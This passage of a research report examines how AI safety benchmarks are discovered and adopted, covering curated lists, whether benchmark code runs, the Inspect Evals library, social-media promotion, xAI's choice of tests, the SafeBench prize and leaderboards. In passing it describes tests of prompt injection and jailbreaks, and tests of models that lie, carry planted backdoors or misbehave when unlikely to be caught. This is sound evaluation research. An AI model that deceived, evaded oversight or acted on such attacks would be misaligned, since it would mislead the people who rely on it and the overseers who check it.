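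In a second experiment, Shen and Sood used a script to download each of 4,814 packages 100 times and left 19,102 others alone. The higher counts didn't measurably increase downloads by other people. But downloads vary so much between packages that the experiment could rule out only effects larger than about 73% on the average.

These results differ from the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues, in which download counts changed what people chose. Shen and Sood suggest that developers examine packages more carefully because a bad choice can break their software, and that many know stars can be bought. They add that AI agents that install packages with little supervision may be less careful.

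The experiment provides little evidence about lists, partly because it added so few stars, but mainly because people normally see a project's stars after they have found the project, whereas they can discover a project through a list. Stars can bring in new visitors if the project appears on GitHub's trending page or in the news feeds of people who follow those who starred it. Shen and Sood kept the number of stars too low to reach the trending page, and the acquaintances who gave stars had a median of nine followers, whose interests had little to do with the packages.

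It also did not test endorsements by named people. Readers can judge a recommendation by the recommender's reputation, but the shop's stars came from unknown accounts about three weeks old.

In March 2017, for *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), Borges and Valente emailed 4,370 people who had recently starred one of GitHub's 5,000 most-starred projects. Of the 777 who answered the relevant question, 567 (73%) said they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. The figure for all developers may well be lower, because the respondents had all recently starred a project and fewer than one in five of those contacted replied.

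The survey may be consistent with the experiment. Every project that Borges and Valente asked about had at least 1,596 stars, and a developer who would notice the difference between 2,000 stars and none might ignore the difference between 20 and none. People can also consider the stars and then decide for other reasons. Only about a quarter of those who answered yes said that stars had a high influence on their decision.

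When the survey asked why people had starred the project, only 36 of 791 respondents (4.6%) mentioned a recommendation from a friend, a website or another developer. This probably understates the role of lists and recommendations, because someone who found a project on a list could truthfully answer that they had starred it because they liked it.

The keeper of a popular list could run an experiment to measure the effect of listing. Of the next hundred evaluations that qualify, the keeper could add a random half as soon as they qualify and the rest six months later, then compare the two groups' downloads over those six months. Because a few evaluations usually get most of the use, even a hundred might be too few to detect anything but a large effect.

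## Author reputation, working code and evaluation libraries

Someone who finds a test on a curated list still has to get it running. Chu and colleagues took their 382 comparison papers from four such lists. They also studied how often the code of safety benchmarks works and whether benchmarks with working code get more citations.

Besides hallucination and jailbreaks, they covered prompt injection, an attack in which someone adds text to a model's input to redirect it. Keyword searches for papers released between 30 November 2022 and 1 November 2024 produced 39 candidates. They removed surveys, papers on other subjects and papers that only used somebody else's benchmark, which left 31, six of them on prompt injection. They regard the 31 as the full set of qualifying benchmarks.

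### Trying to run the code

Of the 31 benchmarks, 27 (87%) had a published code repository, compared with 44% of the other papers. Three of the 27 repositories held only data or other material, and the remaining 24 had code to run.

The two doctoral researchers who tested the code, one senior and one junior, worked independently. They followed the instructions, ran the example scripts and gave up on anything that still didn't work after four hours. When their results differed, the team counted the better result. The exercise took more than 220 hours.

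Two testers got 21 of the 31 benchmarks running (68%), but only 12 (39%) without changing the code. Seven teams had published no code, so those 12 were half of the 24 benchmarks that had any. The most common faults were mismatched versions of other software and file paths that didn't exist on the testers' machine. An experienced programmer can usually fix these, but both testers knew the field, so a newcomer would probably have done worse.

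Twenty-one of the repositories used OpenAI's Python library, which changed its commands in version 1.0. Six of them either didn't specify which version they needed or mixed old and new commands. One tester rewrote the commands following OpenAI's instructions, while the other patched the library or wrote extra code around it. Both got the benchmarks running, but with different undocumented changes.

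Newer benchmarks were no more likely to run than older ones. Only five of the 31 came with flawless installation instructions, and only two had any guidance on responsible use. JailbreakBench includes 940 successful jailbreak responses in plain text without a warning. Chu and colleagues blame academic incentives, because peer reviewers and citation counts reward the paper rather than the code, and because the people who lose time to bad code are often junior researchers with little influence.

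### What the most cited benchmarks had in common

Author reputation had the strongest link with a benchmark's citation density. Chu and colleagues measured reputation by the highest h-index among each benchmark's authors. The h-index is the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each.

The rank correlation between author prominence and citation density was 0.71. In a random pair of the benchmarks, the one with the more prominent author will have the higher citation density about three times in four.

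| Factor | Link with citation density | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest h-index among the authors | Rank correlation 0.71 | Yes |
| Runnable code, compared with no accessible code | Higher, p = 0.004 | Yes |
| Code that ran unchanged, compared with no accessible code | Higher, p = 0.005 | Yes |
| Code that needed changes, compared with no accessible code | No clear difference | No |
| Coding standards and maintenance | No clear correlation | No |
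| Publication status (leading conference, other conference, unpublished) | p = 0.072 | No |
| Region of the authors | p = 0.152 | No |
| Involvement of a company | p = 0.834 | No |

A p-value of 0.004 means that if runnable code made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in a thousand. However, the comparison was with only about seven benchmarks, none of which had accessible code. Only three benchmarks had code that the testers never got running, too few to support any conclusion about broken code. The data also don't show that researchers prefer code that works immediately to code that needs an hour's repair, because the direct comparison was inconclusive.

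To measure coding standards, Chu and colleagues used programs such as Pylint, which scores Python code on errors and style. They conclude that researchers care whether code works, not how well it is written. This is plausible, since most users never look closely at the code. But with 27 repositories, a correlation had to reach nearly 0.4 to be significant, and higher after correcting for multiple tests, so they could have missed a moderate preference for well-written code. The result for publication status was close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so a larger study might find a link.

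They also surveyed 42 researchers with experience in the field. Twenty said that better code made them more willing to cite a paper, and 14 said it made no difference. Thirty-six would accept code that needed some debugging before it ran, but 32 normally spent less than two hours deciding whether a repository was usable. The two testers needed about two hours to get the average working benchmark's example to run, so many potential users would give up on a benchmark of average difficulty at about the time they were going to get it working.

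### Reputation or quality

A correlation of 0.71 is high for this kind of research, but with only 31 cases the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.85, so the link could be anywhere from moderate to very strong.

The link between a benchmark's success and its authors' reputation is much more certain than its cause. Readers may notice a benchmark because they recognise a name on it, which would be the Matthew effect that Merton described. Prominent researchers may also design better tests, or have more former students and collaborators who go on to use them. Chu and colleagues excluded self-citations but not citations by friends and colleagues, and they say they can't separate reputation from the quality of the work.

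Chu and colleagues also ran a regression with eight predictors of citations. The author's h-index had a large positive estimated effect, while the author's total citations had a large negative one. Because these two measures are nearly the same, the opposite signs almost certainly come from having too few cases, and Chu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

Reverse causation is less of a concern for author reputation than for working code. A successful benchmark can raise its author's h-index by at most one, so it can't have created the author's reputation by itself. But the testers ran the code after the benchmarks had collected their citations, and a popular benchmark has more users to report bugs, so popularity may have led to working code. However, benchmarks whose authors updated the code more often did not have significantly more citations.

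Author prominence had no significant link with Pylint scores or maintenance either. This is only weak evidence against the idea that famous researchers are simply more careful, because an evaluation can have tidy code and still contain pointless questions, and nobody in the study judged the quality of the questions.

Measuring adoption by citations rather than actual use probably overstates the importance of reputation and understates that of working code, because researchers can cite a famous benchmark without running it but can't run one that has no code. Among 12 benchmarks whose makers released the code before the paper, 11 gained stars rapidly once the paper came out, so people seem to discover benchmarks mainly through papers. Working code probably matters more when they decide whether to run one.

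### One repair for everyone

An evaluation library removes most of the work of that next stage. Inspect Evals, one of the best-known libraries for safety testing, is built on Inspect, software that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released in May 2024. According to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), a user installs the package with one command and runs a test with a second command that includes the names of the test and the model. To test a different model, the user changes the model name.

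Suppose twenty teams each want to run the same ten tests. If getting the original code to work takes two hours per test, the teams would need 400 hours in total. With a library, one person rewrites each test for the library's software, and every team installs the package once. Rewriting is slow, so it is only worthwhile for tests with enough users. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes giving volunteers five weeks, with a design plan for each test and two rounds of review.

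A library also makes its own tests easier to run than others. Once a team has installed it, adding another test from the library takes a few minutes, plus the fees for running the model, while an outside test may still take an afternoon. The difference matters most when the team doesn't much care which test it runs. *inspect evals*, a funding request from Arcadia Impact, the nonprofit that then managed the library, includes several uses of this kind, such as confirming that equipment works with a new model before the real testing begins.

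Running these evaluations still takes hardware and effort. UK AISI recommends 100 GB of free disk space, and a few tests need 32 GB of memory. Users have also had to check the ported tests themselves. In September 2025, six people at AISI and two at its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave Arcadia Impact detailed feedback. They reported problems including tests that crashed and tests that failed silently, for example because a tool was badly set up. An update to Hugging Face's software had completely broken some evaluations.

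The maintainers compare each port with published results. A contributor runs the test on a leading model, and the score should be within 5% of the original. To save money, contributors often use a random subset of the questions, spending at most $100 or covering 10–20% of the data. This is a weak check for a small test. If the margin means five percentage points, the model's true score is 70% and the subset has 100 questions, a perfect port would fail about 28% of the time by chance, and a port with an error that shifted the score by five points would pass nearly half the time.

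When a port is wrong, everyone who uses the library gets the same wrong result. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn that central libraries could lead to "evaluation monocultures", in which everyone runs the same tests and misses the same things. But one correction can also fix a shared error for everyone, which is much harder when twenty teams have each repaired the code privately.

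### Getting a test into Inspect Evals

AISI created the library with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* described "dozens" of evaluations at launch. There were more than 70 by July 2025 and more than 120 by May 2026, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. AISI sometimes gives a figure of more than 200, probably because it is counting the separate tasks within each evaluation.

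Until May 2026 the maintainers decided which evaluations went into the library. Abbas and colleagues found candidates in technical reports, a newsletter called *The AI Evaluation Substack* and suggestions from users. They ranked the candidates on a roadmap by importance and difficulty, then assigned them to volunteers or advertised them on GitHub. They preferred evaluations that were still hard for leading models, that involved performing tasks instead of answering questions, and that had published results to compare with those of the ported version.

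Inspect Evals' maintainers also preferred tests that were already well known. The library's *Technical Contribution Guide* gives priority to tests with citations or previous use, and to those from a major AI company, a credible academic group or a well-known safety organisation. Tests from less prominent sources are "lower priority", and the maintainers generally turned down tests designed by individuals if nobody else had published or adopted them. These preferences are still in the guide, although the library no longer accepts code for new tests.

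Reputation can therefore help a test twice, first by bringing it citations and then by getting it into a library that selects partly on citations and reputation. The selection rule builds in this cumulative advantage, but it is reasonable for a small team, because judging a test properly takes time and often specialist knowledge. In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact had money from AISI for the equivalent of only 1.2 full-time staff, down from 1.5. It asked for another $50,000 to keep up with bug reports and contributions, and individual grant-makers on the funding site Manifund provided the money.

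The maintainers of one evaluation library may also influence what another library includes, even if the two groups have no contact. Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* advises contributors to check other collections, including EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, for an existing version of a benchmark that they can adapt. A test that already runs in the Harness is therefore easier to port to Inspect Evals.

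The maintainers tried to fill gaps in the library's coverage, and could make an exception to their preferences for a test that met a strategic need. UK AISI's *Evals*, the official index, had 21 entries under "Safeguards" in June 2026, five of which linked to no paper. One of those five checks whether an AI agent considers animal welfare when it buys tickets for a user. Being well known helps a test get in but doesn't guarantee it a place. The index lacked two widely cited jailbreak benchmarks, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, though it had two versions of another, StrongREJECT.

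The number of safety tests in the index depends on what counts as one. The index had 21 entries under "Safeguards", 14 under "Cybersecurity" and six under "Scheming", which covers behaviour such as evading oversight. At least seven more were under other headings, including TruthfulQA under "Knowledge" and a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) under "Assistants". Counting all of these gives about 48 safety tests, some of them versions of the same test, compared with about 70 entries under "Coding". Someone who looked only under "Safeguards" would miss more than half of the safety tests.

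On 8 May 2026 the maintainers of Inspect Evals stopped adding code for new tests to the library and opened a register instead. A new test's code now stays in its author's own repository, and the author submits a short file that points to a fixed version of it. The maintainers say they made the change because tests in a single package needed conflicting versions of other software, and because thorough checks on every submission took too much work.

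Inspect Evals' new entry requirements are almost entirely technical. The test must use Inspect, and its repository must be public and installable. An automatic check confirms that the file is complete and the test isn't a duplicate. Anthropic's model Claude then reviews the code to see whether the test can run, matches its description and contains nothing malicious. Authors should read the guidelines on validity and scoring but aren't required to follow them. The maintainers plan to publish information about quality next to each entry and let users decide how much it matters.

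An unknown researcher now has a much better chance of being listed. But a listed test is less convenient than one inside the package, because the user has to download and install the author's repository separately. The 120 or so older tests, which the maintainers chose partly for their reputation, still need only the package, and will probably keep an advantage as long as that difference lasts.

The register also leaves more of the maintenance to authors, many of whom have failed to keep their code working. A fixed version prevents unexpected changes to a test, but it doesn't make the author update the test when other software changes. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains Inspect Evals. By November 2026, it accepted code changes only from people it had approved in advance and asked everyone else to report problems and send in their test logs.

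### Whether porting raises use

Download figures show that the software is popular, but not which tests people run. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to inspect-ai* lists Inspect Evals with about 456,000 downloads a month but only 687 GitHub stars, probably as of autumn 2026. Pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* records 3.7 million downloads of Inspect itself over 30 days in 2026 and 115.5 million in total.

Most of these downloads are probably automatic. Many organisations' systems reinstall their software every time they test a change, and both sites count those downloads. Even an exact count of users would cover the whole package, so it would not show how many of the 120 tests they ran.

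The clearest example of reuse is Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from computer-security competitions. Michael Schmatz of AISI reports that CAISI based its own version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals. The library evidently influenced which version CAISI ran, and probably saved it a good deal of work. But Cybench was already prominent, so CAISI might well have used it without the library.

Sid Black, also of AISI, says that the library let his team run "a much wider range of evaluations" than it could have otherwise. If this is typical, porting increases the total amount of testing, as well as possibly diverting people from one test to another. Arcadia Impact requested several statements, including Black's, to support its funding application, so disappointed users were unlikely to contribute. His statement is still first-hand evidence from someone who runs evaluations for a living.

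Comparing tests in the library with those outside it would exaggerate the effect of porting, since the maintainers favoured tests that people already cited. It would be better to compare each dataset's downloads before and after porting, with similar tests that the maintainers ported later as the control group. Most of the ports came after Hugging Face changed its counting method, so the figures should be reasonably consistent. The comparison could still mislead if the maintainers ported tests just as interest in them was growing. Downloads would also undercount runs, because the library saves a copy of each dataset and can reuse it.

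Porting a test to an evaluation library probably increases its use, mainly because many people would otherwise give up on setting it up. The increase is likely to be largest for tests that are well regarded but hard to run, and small for multiple-choice questions that any programmer could set up in an hour. Tests in which a model acts in a simulated environment should gain the most, because they need secure, isolated computers as well as working code.

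The choice of software matters more as organisations standardise on Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the safety group Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, abandoned its own system and now builds all its new evaluations with Inspect. METR, which tests what AI agents can do, has built its evaluation platform on Inspect. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, requires Inspect for every test submitted to AISI's autonomous systems suite, so even an excellent test written for other software has to be rebuilt before AISI will accept it into the suite.

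## Recommendations by individuals, advisers and prize juries

Working software helps only people who already want to run a test. They may first hear of the test from a colleague, a company's adviser, a prize jury or a stranger with a large audience on social media. Researchers have mostly studied recommendations on social media, because posts leave a public record and private advice usually doesn't.

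### Two accounts on X

Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, looked for people who regularly share new machine-learning papers with a large audience on X (formerly Twitter) and don't mainly promote themselves. Only two qualified, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. From December 2018 to October 2023, AK shared 9,171 papers and Komatsuzaki 1,273. Half of the posts appeared within 24 hours of a paper's release and 95% within a week, so followers usually saw a paper before it had any citations.

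To find out whether a mention increased a paper's citations, the team paired shared papers with unshared ones from the same year and the same journal or conference. Both papers in a pair had to be free to read and fall into the same bands for number of authors and for the authors' citations and h-indices. Within these limits, a program matched the papers as closely as possible by topic, converting each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. This produced 6,890 pairs for AK and 955 for Komatsuzaki.

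The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the unshared papers. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. The paper's abstract describes the medians as two to three times higher, which is true of Komatsuzaki (2.6 times) but not of AK (1.7 times). The results for the two accounts aren't independent, since AK also posted 65% of the papers Komatsuzaki shared. Komatsuzaki shared only about a seventh as many papers as AK, so the larger gap may mean that followers take more notice of a selective curator, or that a selective curator picks better papers.

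Weissburg and colleagues used peer reviewers' scores to check whether the shared papers were better to begin with. They had scores for both papers in 939 pairs, about 13% of the total, and the shared papers did not score significantly higher. This is useful evidence, but reviewers judge whether a paper deserves publication, not whether other researchers will need to use and cite it. A benchmark with dull methods and convenient questions might get mediocre reviews and still collect thousands of citations, and an experienced curator could probably recognise its usefulness on the day it came out.

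The team also used review scores to estimate how much of the citation gap the posts had caused. They assumed that a post can't change a paper's review score, so any gap in scores between shared and unshared papers must reflect differences in the papers themselves. Their estimate subtracts that gap from the gap in citations:

effect = (C₁ − R₁) − (C₀ − R₀)

Here C is the percentage of papers with citations above a chosen cutoff, R is the percentage with review scores above a cutoff, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for shared and unshared papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of shared papers and 40% of unshared papers are in the top half for citations, and that the corresponding figures for review scores are 52% and 48%. The effect is then (60 − 52) − (40 − 48) = 16 percentage points, compared with a raw citation gap of 20.

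Before this correction, the gap in the real data was 19 percentage points for the top half of papers by citations, 16 for the top quarter and 9 for the top tenth. The correction reduced these estimates, but all remained significantly above zero.

The method depends on hidden differences between papers affecting review scores and citations by the same amount, which seems doubtful. Novelty, hype and practical usefulness probably affect citations more than reviews, and the formula would count the excess as an effect of the post. Reviewers may also have seen the posts, which often appeared before conferences made their decisions. The matching didn't require the unshared papers to have appeared early as preprints, and it couldn't account for authors' institutions because the data were too patchy. A paper from a famous laboratory may attract both curators and citations. Weissburg and colleagues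 acknowledge that only a randomised trial could settle the question.

### Trials with random tweets

Researchers in medicine and the life sciences have run such trials. *If I tweet will you cite later?* (Tonia, Van Oyen and colleagues, 2020) followed up a trial that the same team first reported in 2016. The team had randomly assigned 130 papers from a public-health journal either to no promotion or to posts on the journal's blog, Twitter and Facebook accounts, repeated three times over about three months. After an average of nearly three years, the promoted papers were cited at a 16% higher rate than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% lower to 54% higher. The journal's accounts had few followers at the start, so the trial was a weak test of what a popular account can do.

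Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, used accounts with more reach. The participants were the eleven authors, life scientists who averaged about 15,000 followers when they began. In each round, a coordinator randomly drew five new papers from a journal in the participant's field. The participant tweeted about one in their usual style and said nothing about the other four. Ten rounds per participant gave 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls.

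In the five journals with download figures, people downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as often the day after. Three years later, the tweeted papers had 12% more citations on Google Scholar and 7% more in Web of Science, a database of journal articles, but neither difference was statistically significant. Branch and colleagues calculate that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted papers to detect a 12% increase and 770 to detect a 7% increase.

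They also review three other trials. One promoted half of 694 heart-research articles and found 12% more citations, but it also made the promoted articles free for a day, and a reanalysis found the increase wasn't significant. In another, surgeons with thirteen accounts reported a very large gain in citations, which an outside reanalysis disputed. A campaign for 24 papers in a headache journal, which included press releases, videos and Wikipedia, raised citations by 11% to 19% depending on the database.

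Promoted papers did better in all five trials, and the estimated benefit was between 7% and 19% in all but the disputed surgical trial. These results fit a small benefit better than no benefit. They don't fit a 71% increase, the gap between AK's papers and their matches. An increase that large is above the upper limit in the trial by Tonia and colleagues, and Branch and colleagues would almost certainly have detected it.

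The curators' choice of papers probably explains much of the gap that Weissburg and colleagues found. But a post from AK might also have more effect than a tweet from a biologist. The biologists' tweets averaged 18 clicks each, and about half of the followers of accounts that size are members of the public, who don't write papers. Machine-learning researchers use X heavily and publish quickly, so a reader can cite a preprint within weeks of seeing it.

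Random selection also removes the curator's judgement from the trial. An endorsement may help an excellent but little-noticed paper a lot and an average one very little. If so, a trial with randomly chosen papers would find a small average effect, even though a curator with good judgement could have a larger one.

None of these studies measured whether anyone ran a safety evaluation. The jump in downloads suggests that a post can bring a test to people's attention. But the jump faded within days, and a benchmark becomes established only if people keep using it.

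### Forums, newsletters and project lists

AI safety researchers also share work on two connected websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, often before submitting it to a conference or instead of doing so. Readers vote on posts, and votes from established members count for more. LessWrong's moderators also feature some posts and email them to subscribers. Posts that get early votes stay visible for longer and so can collect more, much as the most downloaded songs in the music experiment could gain more downloads from being at the top of the column. But a vote may only mean that the reader enjoyed the argument, so a post about a test can do well even if nobody runs the test.

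Organisations use the same channels for publicity. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, advertised a $250,000 prize for safety benchmarks on LessWrong. A year later, its newsletter issue *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* described all eight winners, which CAIS and its fellow judges had chosen.

Newsletters can also reach people who decide which evaluations others run. The maintainers of Inspect Evals found some candidates for their library in *The AI Evaluation Substack*, so one mention there could lead a volunteer to rewrite a test for the library, where thousands of people could use it. Senior researchers' reading lists and lists of suggested projects probably have the most influence on newcomers. A student who picks a project from such a list will often use the test it suggests, and may still be using that test years later.

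Audience size can be a poor guide to a recommendation's effect. In the trial by Branch and colleagues, tweets averaged almost 3,000 views but had no detectable effect on citations. Only a handful of people may choose the safety tests for a company's next model, and a single conversation with one of them, which would not show up in citation data, could get a test included in a system card.

### An adviser's tests at xAI

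Links between advisers and tests are clearest at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) described Dan Hendrycks, a director of CAIS, as a safety adviser to xAI. Hendrycks also co-authored several widely used safety tests, including MASK and WMDP, which CAIS developed with other organisations.

WMDP is a 2024 set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. MASK, released in March 2025, tests honesty. An evaluator puts the model in a situation where it has a reason to lie, then asks it separately what it believes, and compares the two answers. A model that is simply mistaken gives the same wrong answer both times and doesn't count as dishonest.

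xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published that August, names both tests. It also names the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has practical questions about laboratory work with viruses and which Hendrycks also co-wrote, and two benchmarks that had won prizes from CAIS, Cybench and BioLP-bench. MASK has the most important role. The framework allows xAI to release a model only if it is dishonest in fewer than half of MASK's cases. Its equivalent rule for biological and chemical weapons uses a private set of questions instead of VCT or WMDP.

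MASK therefore went from publication to part of a company's release rule in about five months. But the rule's limit, a dishonesty rate of 50%, was loose. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports rates of 43% for Grok 4, the company's main model when it adopted the rule, and 27% for Grok 4.20, both on a modified version of MASK.

VCT provides better evidence that people shared information privately. A February draft of the framework from xAI (2025) already included VCT, but the paper that introduced the test came out only in April. The draft gave an average score of 22.1% for expert virologists and 35.4% for the best models as of January. xAI can't have chosen the test because of the paper's citations, and most likely heard about it from people involved in making it. It may have heard through Hendrycks or through SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that also helped create VCT and that xAI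 says it worked with closely on biological risks.

The Grok 4.20 card, from April 2026, reports results on ten published tests, counting the three parts of the biology benchmark LAB-Bench as one. Hendrycks has some connection with seven of the ten. He co-authored five: MASK, WMDP, VCT, Humanity's Last Exam (which xAI used to check whether Grok is overconfident) and AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out malicious tasks such as fraud. The other two, Cybench and AgentDojo, had won first prizes from a jury he sat on.

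This overlap doesn't show that Hendrycks recommended any of them. He has worked on so many popular tests that they would probably turn up often in the system card of a company he had never advised. xAI also used tests from two competitors, a sycophancy test from Anthropic and a persuasion test from OpenAI. And a company might choose an adviser because it already thinks well of his work. Comparing xAI's choices with those of similar companies would help, as would checking whether its choices changed when Hendrycks started or stopped advising it.

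xAI kept the same named tests and the same MASK threshold in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December. The version in force since 30 June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), names no tests and gives no numerical thresholds. It says only that xAI uses benchmarks and regularly checks that they are adequate. The company may still run all the same tests, but its policy no longer commits it to any of them. A recommendation that gets a test into a company's policy may therefore have an effect for less than a year.

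### BBQ at Anthropic

BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, is another case of overlap between a test's authors and a company's staff. Each item describes a short scene with two people from different social groups, then asks a question such as which of them is bad with technology. In half of the items the scene doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is that it can't be determined. A model that names the older person instead is relying on a stereotype.

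A team at New York University released BBQ in 2021. One of its members, Samuel Bowman, later joined Anthropic, which reported BBQ scores in its model card for Claude 2 in 2023 and in later model cards. Hiring someone who helped write a test could make a company more likely to use it, because that person can explain how to run it and what the scores mean.

However, OpenAI has also reported BBQ scores, and BBQ was already a well-known test of bias in chat models when Anthropic began reporting it, so Anthropic might easily have picked it without Bowman. Staff can also bring tests to other companies without moving there. Bowman co-authored Petri 2.0, an Anthropic tool for finding bad behaviour in models, and xAI built its own auditing tool on it.

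### The SafeBench jury

The CAIS prize, called SafeBench, opened on 25 March 2024 and accepted entries until 25 February 2025. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, provided the $250,000. The four judges were Hendrycks, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, Bo Li of the University of Chicago and Mark Greaves of AI2050, a programme that funds AI research.

CAIS asked for benchmarks in four areas: robustness (including resistance to attack), monitoring, alignment, and uses of AI that reduce wider risks. The judges considered how clearly an entry assessed safety, whether progress on it would be beneficial, and how easy its results would be to measure. Entries should also be suitably difficult, distinguish fine differences between models and include code, according to an outside listing, *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*. CAIS also required entrants to put their code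 and data on GitHub unless the material was dangerous. This requirement is much stricter than those for curated lists, and it should exclude the many benchmarks that have no code.

Nearly a hundred teams entered, and CAIS announced eight winners in April 2025. The table compares the winners with xAI's two frameworks from 2025 and its Grok 4.20 card.

| Winner | Prize | What it tests | Use by xAI |
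|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Hacking, with 40 challenges from security competitions | In both frameworks; score in the card |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether agents resist prompt injection | Score in the card |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model | None mentioned |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Finding mistakes in laboratory instructions | In both frameworks; no score in the card |
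| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Attacks on 40 real weaknesses in web applications | None mentioned |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Jailbreaks of models that accept images | None mentioned |
| Poser | $20,000 | Methods of detecting models that only pretend to be aligned | None mentioned |
| SAD | $20,000 | What a model knows about itself and its situation | None mentioned |

The prize can't explain how Cybench first became popular, because Anthropic and the British and American AI safety institutes had all used it by the time of the award. The Center for AI Safety mentioned their use of it when announcing the winners. Two research centres at Stanford developed Cybench together, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. Its authors released it in August 2024.

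The institutes' early use of Cybench may have helped it win. The Center for AI Safety says on its winners' page that the judges emphasised how applicable the three first-prize benchmarks were to testing leading models. Two governments and a leading company had already used Cybench for that purpose, which was strong evidence of its applicability. A jury that rewards practical tests will tend to choose some that are already being adopted, and the prize will then seem more influential than it was.

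Cybench also had advantages unrelated to the jury. It gives a single success rate that can be compared across models, and its tasks come from competitions with known solutions. Companies needed evidence about hacking as their models improved, and few public tests could provide it. xAI reported that Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the challenges, up from 43% for Grok 4. It concluded that the new model did not substantially increase the risk of cyberattacks, because the score was no higher than those of other leading models. This argument works only with a test that other companies have used, so Cybench's existing popularity was a reason for xAI to choose it.

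### After the prize

xAI mentioned or reported three of the winning tests in documents from after the award. Of these, BioLP-bench is perhaps the most likely to have been adopted partly because of its prize. Igor Ivanov was its only author, so it lacked the institutional backing of a test from Stanford. It won a prize in April 2025, and by August xAI listed it among the benchmarks it used. The prize may have brought it to xAI's attention, or Hendrycks may have known of it as a judge and mentioned it as an adviser. But xAI had been choosing biology tests since at least February, before the winners were public, and there weren't many to choose from.

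BioLP-bench also shows that naming a benchmark in a policy does not guarantee that a company will report a result on it. xAI named it again in December 2025, but the Grok 4.20 card four months later has no result for it. The card instead gives a score on ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test of a similar skill from LAB-Bench. xAI may have preferred ProtocolQA because BioLP-bench asks for open-ended answers, which are harder to score. It may also have run BioLP-bench and left out the result.

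AgentDojo appeared in xAI's card a year after the prize, with attacks succeeding against Grok 4.20 in 33% of cases. But Invariant Labs, which developed it with ETH Zurich, points out that AgentDojo had already been on the programme of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024 and had attracted a lot of interest. Similarly, xAI named Cybench four months after the prize, but by then it had been out for a year and several prominent organisations had used it.

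Some of the other five winners would be awkward for any developer to report. Poser consists of 324 pairs of models, in which one behaves well and the other misbehaves when it is unlikely to be caught. Researchers use it to test whether a detection method can tell the two apart from their internal workings. It scores the detection method, so a company with a new model has nothing to enter in its system card. BackdoorLLM, which won as much money as Cybench, mostly compares ways of tampering with models. Such tests may be very useful to researchers even if they never appear in a release document.

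This explanation doesn't cover every case. SAD has more than 13,000 questions that a company could run on a new model, and JailBreakV has 28,000 test inputs. Grok accepts images, so JailBreakV would suit it, but xAI relied on its own private jailbreak tests. Other developers may have used any of the five, and one company's documents can't show how widely a test has spread.

CAIS presumably has scores for all the entries, so it could compare how use of the winners and the closest runners-up changed after April 2025. However, eight winners would be too few to detect a modest effect.

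### Funders

A prize mostly rewards tests that exist or that someone already plans to build, but funders can also influence which tests get built. In November 2023 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for benchmarks of how well AI agents perform consequential real-world tasks. Grants from a call like this pay for the programmers, computing and human testers that make tests of agents much more expensive than lists of questions. The funder's interests then affect adoption indirectly, because a test that is too expensive to build without a grant can be adopted only if someone funds it.

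The supply of tests can also shrink when a funder withdraws. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had planned an earlier contest, open until August 2023, with prizes of $50,000 to $100,000 for benchmark ideas and up to $500,000 in total. CAIS advertised it on the Effective Altruism Forum. When a reader there asked why the contest's website was down, another commenter replied that the contest was off, probably because it had lost its funding. The later SafeBench competition offered half as much money and excluded benchmarks released before the competition opened.

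## Leaderboards and safety indexes

A prize jury or an adviser recommends a test once, but the people who run a leaderboard recommend the same tests again each time they add a model. They choose which tests to include and how much weight to give each one, and either choice can change which model looks safest. Safety indexes grade companies instead of models, but they often use scores copied from leaderboards, so both choices affect the companies' grades too.

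### Two models and three tests

Researchers at Stanford University run HELM Safety, a leaderboard that scores models from 0 to 1 on five tests, with higher scores meaning safer. The table shows the scores of Grok 4.3, from xAI, and GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on three of the tests as of the end of May 2026. The scores appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

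| Test | What earns a high score | Grok 4.3 | GLM 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| BBQ | Answering without stereotypes | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but answering harmless ones | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Average of all three | | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Average without XSTest | | 0.77 | 0.90 |

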